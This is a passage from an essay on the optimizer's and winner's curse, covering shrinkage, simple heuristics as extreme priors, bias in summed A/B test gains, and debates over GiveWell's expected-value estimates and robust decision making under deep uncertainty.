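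Haldane and Madouros studied 8,500 American banks, of which 442 failed. All five standard indicators of a bank's health helped explain the failures in the sample. But when they fitted their models to small samples and used them to predict failures among other banks, a single indicator of liquidity did better than all five together.

Brighton says he selected his examples to show why variance matters, so they can't be used to estimate how often simple methods win. The burglary example covers only one burglar, and a detective who had mapped eight of his crimes would not know that his crossover point was nine.

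He is right that people can compare rules without knowing the best one, as investors do when they test equal weights. But he also says that the Bayesian approach makes variance irrelevant, because it takes one model of the world as true. That criticism is fair to make of plug-in optimisation, and of anyone who is too sure of her model, but it is wrong about Bayesian decisions in general. The investor who held 8.8% of the plug-in portfolio did so because she averaged over what the true returns might be, and she accepted a large bias to reduce variance.

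Choosing the method with the lowest measured error is also optimisation, over methods instead of actions, and is subject to the same curse.

### Simple rules as extreme priors

The most serious challenge to the idea that ignoring information helps comes from Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*. They start from regularised regression, which pulls fitted weights towards a pattern the analyst considers likely before seeing the data. The stronger her prior, the stronger the pull. In an earlier abstract, they state that two such models provably turn into take-the-best and tallying, two well-known simple rules, as their priors become more extreme. Tallying counts the facts in favour of each option and weights them equally.

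Ordinary regression, which has no prior, thus lies at one end of a scale and a simple rule at the other. Parpart and colleagues found that intermediate settings predicted better than either extreme in all their simulations. They conclude that giving information less weight works better than ignoring it. They also conclude that simple rules succeed because their implicit priors resemble the real structure of the problem, not because they are simple.

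Shrinkage explains why the middle of the scale has an advantage. Suppose many unrelated predictors have true weights that vary around a known common value with a variance of 1, and regression estimates each weight with an independent error of variance $v$. Equal weighting uses the common value for all of them. The best intermediate rule keeps a fraction $1/(1+v)$ of each estimate's distance from that value. The table gives the average squared error of a weight.

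| Error variance of the fitted weights | Regression | Equal weights | Best intermediate rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (little data) | 4.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 (much data) | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

With little data, equal weighting easily beats regression, as Dawes and Gigerenzer emphasise. The intermediate rule beats both in every row, but never cuts the error of the better of the two by more than half. With little data, it improves on equal weighting by only a fifth.

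The forecaster must also choose roughly the right fraction of each deviation to keep. In this example, an intermediate rule beats equal weights only if it keeps less than twice the best fraction. With little data, the best fraction is 0.2, so someone who keeps half of each deviation gets an error of 1.25 and would have done better with equal weights. Equal weights can therefore be a sensible choice for a forecaster who cannot find a better fraction, even though one exists. If she has enough past cases to test several fractions, there seems to be little reason to consider only equal weights.

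Brighton replies that rewriting a simple rule as a Bayesian model with a suitable prior proves little. Such a rewrite explains the rule's success by how well the prior matches the environment, but in the problems he cares about, nobody knows the environment's structure. He adds that some methods succeed despite their false assumptions, and sometimes because of them. This is a good defence of choosing methods by testing them, but it doesn't answer the simulations. They compared prediction errors, which is the kind of evidence Brighton recommends, and the simple rules came second.

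### Summed gains from online experiments

Large websites test thousands of changes and launch the ones that do well, after showing each change to a random sample of users. A company may measure what a team achieved in a year by adding up the estimated gains from everything the team launched. This total is biased by the satisficer's curse, which adds up over every launch. Lee and Shen (2018) studied this bias at Airbnb in *Winner's Curse*.

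With normal errors, the size of the bias is easy to work out. If a feature has a true effect of $\mu$, its test has a standard error of $\sigma$, and the company launches it when the estimate exceeds $k$, the test adds an average of

$$\sigma\,\phi\!\left(\frac{k-\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

to the overstatement, where $\phi$ is the standard normal density. Summing over all tests gives the total bias. A feature whose true effect is right at the threshold adds the most, $0.4\sigma$, while features that are clearly good or clearly bad add almost nothing.

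A company can estimate the real total by keeping a small group of users on the old version of the site and comparing them with everyone else. A shortfall in that comparison is evidence of disappointment but not, on its own, evidence that the company launched the wrong features. Suppose the company runs 200 tests, the true effects average zero with a standard deviation of 0.2% of revenue, and each test has a standard error of 0.2%. Launching costs nothing and the effects add up. The table gives averages in percent of revenue.

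| Launch rule | Features launched | Summed estimates | Real gain | Disappointment | Regret against the Bayes-optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any positive estimate | 100 | 22.6 | 11.3 | 11.3 | 0.0 |
| Estimate at least 1.96 standard errors above zero | 17 | 8.6 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 7.0 |
| Launch nothing | 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 11.3 |

Under the first rule, the estimated gain is twice the actual gain, but no other rule could do better with these tests. The correct posterior mean is half of each estimate, so it is positive exactly when the estimate is. A manager who responded to the shortfall by requiring statistical significance would cut it by more than half but lose 7% of revenue. A higher threshold would be right if launching a feature had a cost or if most ideas were harmful, but she couldn't infer that from the shortfall alone. The shortfall may also have other causes, such as features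 that duplicate each other's effects or lose their novelty.

The inflated totals do lead to bad decisions when a company uses them to compare teams. *Overcoming the winner's curse* (2024), a document from Amazon, warns that they can distort how a company divides resources between product groups. Suppose two teams each run 100 tests and launch everything with a positive estimate. Their ideas are equally good, with the same spread of true effects as before, but the standard error is 0.1% in the first team's tests and 0.4% in the second's. The first team reports a total gain of 8.9% and delivers 7.1%. The second reports 17.8% and delivers 3.6%, so a company that funds the team with the higher reported total will choose the one that achieved half as much.

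The Amazon document recommends Smith and Winkler's remedy, which is to replace each estimate with its posterior mean. Gelman gave similar advice in *Use multilevel modeling to correct for the “winner’s curse”*, after a reader asked him about Airbnb's work. A multilevel model of this kind is a form of empirical Bayes. It would shrink the first team's estimates to about 80% of their original size and the second team's to about 20%, which would put the first team ahead.

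## The dispute over expected value under deep uncertainty

Someone choosing between charities, or between policies whose effects will last a century, usually has too few past results to estimate a prior, unlike a company that tests thousands of product changes. Under deep uncertainty, a decision maker cannot justify a single probability distribution over the outcomes, and people disagree about whether she should still try to maximise expected value. The most open debate has been around GiveWell, a non-profit that researches charities and recommends the ones where it thinks donations do the most good.

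### Karnofsky's case against literal estimates

In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), co-founder Holden Karnofsky argued against donors who multiply several rough guesses to estimate a charity's value per dollar, then give to the charity with the highest estimate. These donors admit that the estimate is rough, but say this doesn't matter because it is as likely to be too low as too high.

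Karnofsky compares this to preferring a restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars to one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. A website that ranked beers had avoided the mistake by giving every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average of 3.66. With $v$ real reviews averaging $R$, a beer's score was

$$\frac{v}{v+10}\,R+\frac{10}{v+10}\,3.66 .$$

The first restaurant would score 3.97 by this formula and the second 4.70. This is ordinary shrinkage, but the site gave no formal reason for choosing ten, and Karnofsky recalls that its rankings changed dramatically when it lowered the number. With charities, even the average to shrink towards is unknown. It could be the average for deworming charities, health charities or all charitable spending, and nobody has measured any of these.

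David Barry, a reader, calculated how much the choice matters. He took a published estimate of $100 per life saved and assumed it described a charity in the top 5% of its kind. A typical charity of that kind then saves a life for about $260 if the middle 95% differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of ten, and for about $4,500 if they differ by a factor of 10,000.

Karnofsky also applies shrinkage to "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger demands a few dollars and threatens to do enormous harm if he doesn't get them. Suppose the values of one's actions are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and someone claims that an action is worth $X$. If the error in the claim also has a standard deviation of $X$, the posterior mean is

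$$\frac{X}{X^2+1}.$$

A claim of 1 is then worth 0.5, a claim of 10 about 0.1 and a claim of 100 about 0.01. By contrast, a donor who thinks she is being cautious by giving the claim a 0.01% chance of being true will give in to any large enough threat.

Toby Ord, a philosopher who co-founded the charity adviser Giving What We Can, replied that the values in such cases are not normally distributed. That weakens the result less than one might expect. Let $p(\mu)$ be any prior density with a finite mean, and let $\phi$ be the standard normal density. The posterior mean is

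$$\frac{\int \mu\,p(\mu)\,\phi(1-\mu/X)\,d\mu}{\int p(\mu)\,\phi(1-\mu/X)\,d\mu}.$$

As $X$ grows, $\phi(1-\mu/X)$ approaches the constant $\phi(1)$, which cancels and leaves the prior mean. The donor therefore ends up ignoring the claim, whatever the shape of her prior. But her prior mean may be high. If she thinks one action in a thousand is worth 10,000 and the rest average zero with a standard deviation of 1, her prior mean is 10. A claim of 10,000 with an error of the same size raises her estimate to about 16, most of which comes from her prior. Under Karnofsky's normal prior, the same claim would give an estimate of 0.0001.

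The assumption about the error is more fragile. If the error's standard deviation stayed at 1 however large the claim, the posterior mean under the normal prior would be $X/2$, which grows without limit as the claim grows. The posterior mean falls towards zero only if the standard deviation grows faster than the square root of the claim. That is plausible for a threat invented on the spot, but much less so for a large effect measured in a careful trial.

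### One model or many

In GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), Karnofsky broadened the argument. Sequence thinking puts a best guess for every factor into one model and accepts whatever decision follows. Cluster thinking looks at a decision from several perspectives, such as an explicit calculation, expert opinion and the record of similar projects, and limits the influence of each according to how robust it is. He calls a perspective robust if more information or a better model would be unlikely to change it.

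His example compares a charity that vaccinates children with one whose research might make space colonisation more likely. The sequence thinker halves the estimate for vaccination twice. She cuts the estimate for space research by 95% because it is speculative, then by 75%, 80% and 95% for doubts about the organisation, expert opinion and track record. That leaves 1/8,000 of the original estimate, but space research still ranks higher if that estimate was more than 2,000 times the one for vaccination. The cluster thinker counts the calculation as one point in favour of space research and lets the other perspectives outweigh it. If an argument is very uncertain, she gives it no more weight when it implies a 100,000-fold advantage than when it implies a tenfold one.

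Karnofsky's main reason is that long calculations tend to leave things out. The economist Robin Hanson once argued for cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) from ten propositions, giving each a probability between 50% and 80%. At 65% each, the chance that all ten hold is about 1.3%. If one of them should have been given a probability of one in 100,000, the chance would be about one in five million. Omissions of this kind usually make unconventional plans look too good.

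A cap on extreme claims does more good on average only if enough of those claims are inflated. Suppose one charity certainly does 1 unit of good, and another does 1,000 units if a speculative argument is right and nothing otherwise. A donor who gives the argument a 1% chance expects 10 units from the second charity and chooses it. If she caps the promised value at 10 units, she expects only 0.1 and chooses the first. If her 1% is accurate, the cap loses 9 units on average. If the real chance is one in 10,000, the cap gains 0.9. The cap therefore does better only if more than 10 in 11 of her 1% arguments are inflated to this degree. A Bayesian who knew that proportion would make the same choice without a cap. Karnofsky gives good reasons to expect inflated claims but doesn't estimate how common they are.

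His companion article, GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, objects to treating a well-founded 50% and a guessed 50% alike. For a single bet at fixed stakes, the two should count the same if both are final probabilities. Before betting, though, the decision maker should treat them differently, because research could change the guess. If she picked the guess from a long list because it made a project look best, it probably isn't her final probability yet.

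Karnofsky thinks the world needs more sequence thinking, which relies on explicit models, because it exposes assumptions and produces ideas that deferring to conventional opinion would suppress. But he recommends cluster thinking for the final choice, and regards both methods as workable approximations to an ideal that nobody can compute.

### Chris Smith's objection to the Bayesian remedy

Chris Smith worked as an analyst at GiveWell for about two and a half years, mostly managing its main cost-effectiveness models. In 2019 he argued in *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*, published on the website Coverage Critic, that the Bayesian remedy rarely works for the problems that most need it. He accepts that it may be excellent for an organisation with many past forecasts and precise measurements of their outcomes. Charity evaluators seldom have either, and some of the causes they consider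 are entirely new.

He calls the remedy a "wrong-way reduction", the writer David Chapman's term for replacing a hard problem with a simple method that requires something nobody has. As an example, he tries to estimate the chance that someone will build a working computer copy of a human brain in his lifetime. He thinks of one in 10,000, then one in 100, and settles on one in 1,000. The value of a project that depends on this chance could easily be ten times higher or lower than his estimate implies. When people compare many such projects, the ones that rank highest will tend to be those they overestimated.

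Chris Smith objects to two common ways of supplying the missing prior. The first is to treat all possibilities as equally likely. This works for finding a friend who is one block away in an unknown direction, but it is dangerous for judging a vitamin supplement at three times the dose that researchers tested. In that case, the analyst could ask an expert instead of assuming that the unknown dose-response curve is as likely to bend up as down. The second is Karnofsky's, which relies on intuition as an unstated prior. Smith replies that anyone who really has a prior can draw it and calculate with it, so Karnofsky is recommending careful judgement, which shouldn't be called Bayesian. The point about the name is fair, but careful judgement could still pull estimates in the right direction.

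### The replies

Readers made three main replies in the discussion that followed. One was that you can always specify a prior, and that any particular prior is as hard to attack as to defend. Specifying a prior is easy, but Smith and Winkler's guarantee applies only if the prior matches how the true values arise. Another reader showed what can happen when it doesn't, using an example about coins that works with the following numbers.

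A gambler wants the coin that lands heads most often. She knows that one coin lands heads 70% of the time. Another 20 coins are fair, but she doesn't know this and considers every rate of heads from 0 to 100% equally likely. She flips each of the 20 coins five times. Under her prior, a coin with four heads has a posterior mean of 5/7, or 71%, so she prefers it to the 70% coin. At least one of the fair coins will get four or more heads 98% of the time. She therefore picks the best coin less than 2% of the time, while choosing at random among all 21 would find it 4.8% of the time.

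The gambler could have noticed her mistake by counting the coins that landed the same way all five times. Her prior implies that about seven of the 20 will, but with fair coins only about one will. Someone who compares many similar charities and later measures their results can check a prior in the same way, but this isn't possible for a single unprecedented project, so Chris Smith's objection holds there.

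A second reply was that the curse often leaves the ranking of options unchanged. This is correct for options of the same kind with equally reliable estimates (see the section on Bayesian corrections). The reply doesn't help a donor who is comparing malaria nets, which are backed by many trials, with a programme supported by one surprising study. It also doesn't help her decide whether a charity's estimate meets a fixed standard.

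The remaining reply, that critics must show that some other procedure does better, is the most damaging to Chris Smith's suggestion of favouring projects that look good under several models. If someone picks the project that passes the most tests, the curse applies to the number of tests passed. Suppose 20 equally good projects each face ten independent tests, and each has an even chance of passing any of them. A typical project passes five, but the one with the most passes averages 7.9. Using several models may well reduce the error, as more evidence usually does, but the project chosen will still tend to look better than it is.

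The same critic asked what advice would suit someone who picks the best-looking project but not someone who evaluates projects drawn at random. One sensible answer from the discussion was to search harder for arguments against the top-ranked project as the list of candidates gets longer. That works with or without formal probabilities. But the demand for evidence applies to both sides, since nobody in the exchange showed that explicit priors lead to better donations either.

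### How GiveWell adjusts its estimates

GiveWell's models multiply the size of a problem by the effect of a programme, divide by its cost, and express the result as a multiple of the value of giving the money directly to poor households. *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models*, which GiveWell published in December 2023, explains that GiveWell corrects the inputs instead of the final figure.

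| Programme | Share of the measured effect that GiveWell keeps | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Malaria drugs given to children in the rainy season | Nearly all | Good trials with consistent results |
| Vitamin A supplements | 74% | Possibly weaker trials, and a less well understood mechanism |
| Deworming, effect on adult income | 13% | No replication, and small effects on schooling and other intermediate outcomes |

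The deworming study found that childhood treatment raised adult income by 10%. GiveWell keeps 13% of that effect, so it counts an increase of about 1.3%. It sets these adjustments by judgement and doesn't write down a prior distribution. Under the usual shrinkage formula with a prior mean of zero, keeping 13% implies that the standard deviation of the study's error is about 2.6 times that of the prior. The adjustments differ so much between programmes that they can change which one ranks first.

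Noah Haber, who won a prize in GiveWell's 2022 contest for criticism of its work, recommended a pessimistic rule: give every input a probability distribution, then rank programmes by a low percentile of the resulting distribution, such as the 20th. GiveWell replied that it already corrects its inputs for uncertainty, so using a low percentile would penalise uncertain programmes twice. Suppose the correct posterior is normal for two programmes, with mean 10 and standard deviation 2 for the first, and mean 14 and standard deviation 8 for the second. Their 20th percentiles are 8.3 and 7.3, so Haber's rule would pick the first, although its expected value is 4 lower.

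GiveWell's reply is right if the corrections are good, but GiveWell found inputs that nobody had corrected. It had cut the estimated effect of malaria nets by 59% in Chad and by 14% in neighbouring Nigeria to account for insecticide resistance in mosquitoes. The difference made nets look twice as effective in Nigeria, but it was based on tests so noisy that results within many countries ranged from 0% to 100%. *Why GiveWell should use complete uncertainty quantification* argues for quantifying the uncertainty in every parameter, which would allow a formal Bayesian correction of the final figure. GiveWell prefers to adjust the inputs because its staff find it easier to judge whether an effect on income is plausible than whether a final multiple is.

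GiveWell also concedes that it doesn't know whether its adjustments bring the estimates closer to the truth, since it seldom observes the true values. GiveWell's *Lookback* (2026) gives the example of a deworming programme in India, to which GiveWell had directed about $10 million since 2013. Before the work began, GiveWell hadn't paid for surveys of how many children were already receiving treatment, so it could not reliably measure the programme's effect.

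Uncertainty can also affect a recommendation separately from the estimate. The news site Devex reported that GiveWell removed deworming from its list of top charities because the effect was too uncertain, while still estimating it to be highly cost-effective. If the estimate already includes the right correction, a donor who wants only to do the most good has no reason to prefer a more certain charity with a lower estimate. She would have a reason if her goal were instead to be confident of doing some good.

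### Robust satisficing for long-term policy

Planners of reservoirs or climate policy have a similar problem and get even less feedback. Many use Robust Decision Making, a method that Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at the RAND Corporation. They simulate each policy in many possible futures, without assigning probabilities to them, and look for a policy that performs acceptably in as many of them as possible. Unlike Ben-Haim's info-gap method, this doesn't start from a best estimate.

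The philosophers Andreas Mogensen and David Thorstad raise two challenges to this rule in *Tough Enough?* (2022). One is that robustness may seem attractive only because people implicitly treat it as a probability of success. Suppose one policy works in a dry or a moderate future, and another works only in a wet one. The first works in two futures out of three. If the planner divides the wet future into three kinds of flood, the second works in three out of five. The ranking therefore depends on how she lists the futures, as it would if she gave each one equal probability. She could avoid counting by preferring a policy only if it is acceptable in every future where its rival is and in at least one more, but that would leave these two policies unranked.

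The other challenge is to explain why a planner should satisfice rather than maximise some measure that takes robustness into account. If two policies both meet the standard in every future, but one always does better, the bare rule gives no reason to prefer the better one. Mogensen and Thorstad look partly to voting theory for a justification. The planner can treat each future as a voter who approves or rejects each policy, so she doesn't have to compare the size of a gain in one future with that of a loss in another. This argument is most convincing when the standard marks a real boundary, such as the point at which a city runs out of water. When benefits rise smoothly, simply approving or rejecting each policy ignores information that the planner has.

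### Small worlds

Leonard Savage, whose 1954 book *The Foundations of Statistics* is the classic defence of maximising expected utility, limited the theory's scope himself. He contrasted two proverbs, "look before you leap" and "you can cross that bridge when you come to it". Taken to its extreme, looking before you leap would require a person to list every possible state of the world and choose one plan for her whole life. Savage thought nobody could plan even a picnic that way. In practice, people apply the theory to a "small world", a simplified problem that ignores most distinctions between states. Savage had no general rule for choosing a good small world and thought the choice depended on judgement and experience.

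Critics of expected value often cite this passage, and it supports part of their case. The analyst who considered only a straight line was maximising correctly within a small world that left out the curve. But Savage's limit doesn't support any particular alternative. A planner who requires acceptable results in every future on her list has also left most futures off it. Both the analyst and the planner need some reason to think that what they omitted wouldn't change the decision.

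### A standard or a procedure

Several readers of Karnofsky's 2011 essay pointed out that he hadn't argued against maximising expected value. Ord distinguished the aim of choosing the option with the highest expected value from the method of calculating it. Dario Amodei, who had worked out the mathematics for the essay, thought Karnofsky was making a general practical objection, rather than rejecting the aim or merely criticising particular calculations. He wrote in a comment on the essay that expected value may be a fine goal but is often a poor "operating framework", because it is too hard to compute explicitly and rules of thumb tend to be more reliable. He added that one could in principle explain the Second World War by simulating every particle on Earth, but the attempt would lead to bad results.

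On this view, expected utility is a standard for judging choices, and a person may meet it best by following a rule of thumb. The success of simple rules therefore does not refute the theory. If an investor earns more with equal weights than with weights estimated to be optimal, then equal weights are the better choice by that standard. However, this view also makes the theory much less useful as advice, because following the theory no longer requires calculating anything.

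The reply doesn't address Chris Smith's more basic doubt about whether the right probabilities exist. The complete class theorem doesn't settle this, because it doesn't identify a prior that anyone should hold. If several priors are equally reasonable, "the option with the highest expected value" may not refer to a single option.

"Expected value" could mean the value that follows from the decision maker's present guesses, but those may contain mistakes that she would correct if she thought longer. Under the idea of ideal reflection, her estimate should instead match what she expects a perfectly careful version of herself to conclude from the same evidence. Her first calculation is then a noisy measurement of that conclusion. Suppose the ideal estimates for ten projects have a standard deviation of one, and her own calculations miss them by independent errors with the same standard deviation.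 If all the distributions are normal, the project with her highest figure will have an ideal estimate about 1.1 below that figure on average. A figure that she calls an expected value can therefore suffer from the curse even before anyone compares it with the outcome.

Ideal reflection gives her a reason to correct her own reasoning as well as her data, but it gives a single answer only if careful versions of herself would agree. Suppose two of them start from different but reasonable priors and consider a plan worth 1,000 if it succeeds. One gives it a 0.1% chance of success and the other gives it 10%, so its expected value is 1 for the first and 100 for the second. A safe alternative is worth 10. The plan is better if she gives the optimistic version a weight above about 9%, but neither version can tell her what weight to use.

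### Three claims about simple rules

People who defend simple rules under deep uncertainty may be making any of three claims, which need different kinds of support. The mildest is that such rules save effort. GiveWell avoids formal distributions partly because specifying one for every input would take its researchers a long time. Testing this claim means comparing the time saved with the value lost. Someone who maximises value net of their own effort can accept the result.

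A stronger claim is that simple rules lose less value than explicit optimisation, even if we ignore the effort each takes. Karnofsky claims this when he writes that cluster thinking leads to better decisions. Supporting the claim requires comparing the two methods' regret against a stated benchmark, or at least their results on the same problems. His arguments about missing factors and impaired judgement make the claim plausible for speculative projects, but they don't provide that comparison. Even if simple rules did better, that would count against plug-in optimisation, not against expected value as a standard.

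The most ambitious claim is that a simple rule can be rational even if it loses more value than optimising would. Someone might hold that a public body should guarantee tolerable results in every future it has considered, or that nobody is obliged to seek the best when something is good enough. Evidence from simulations or track records can neither support nor refute this claim, because it concerns what people ought to aim at.
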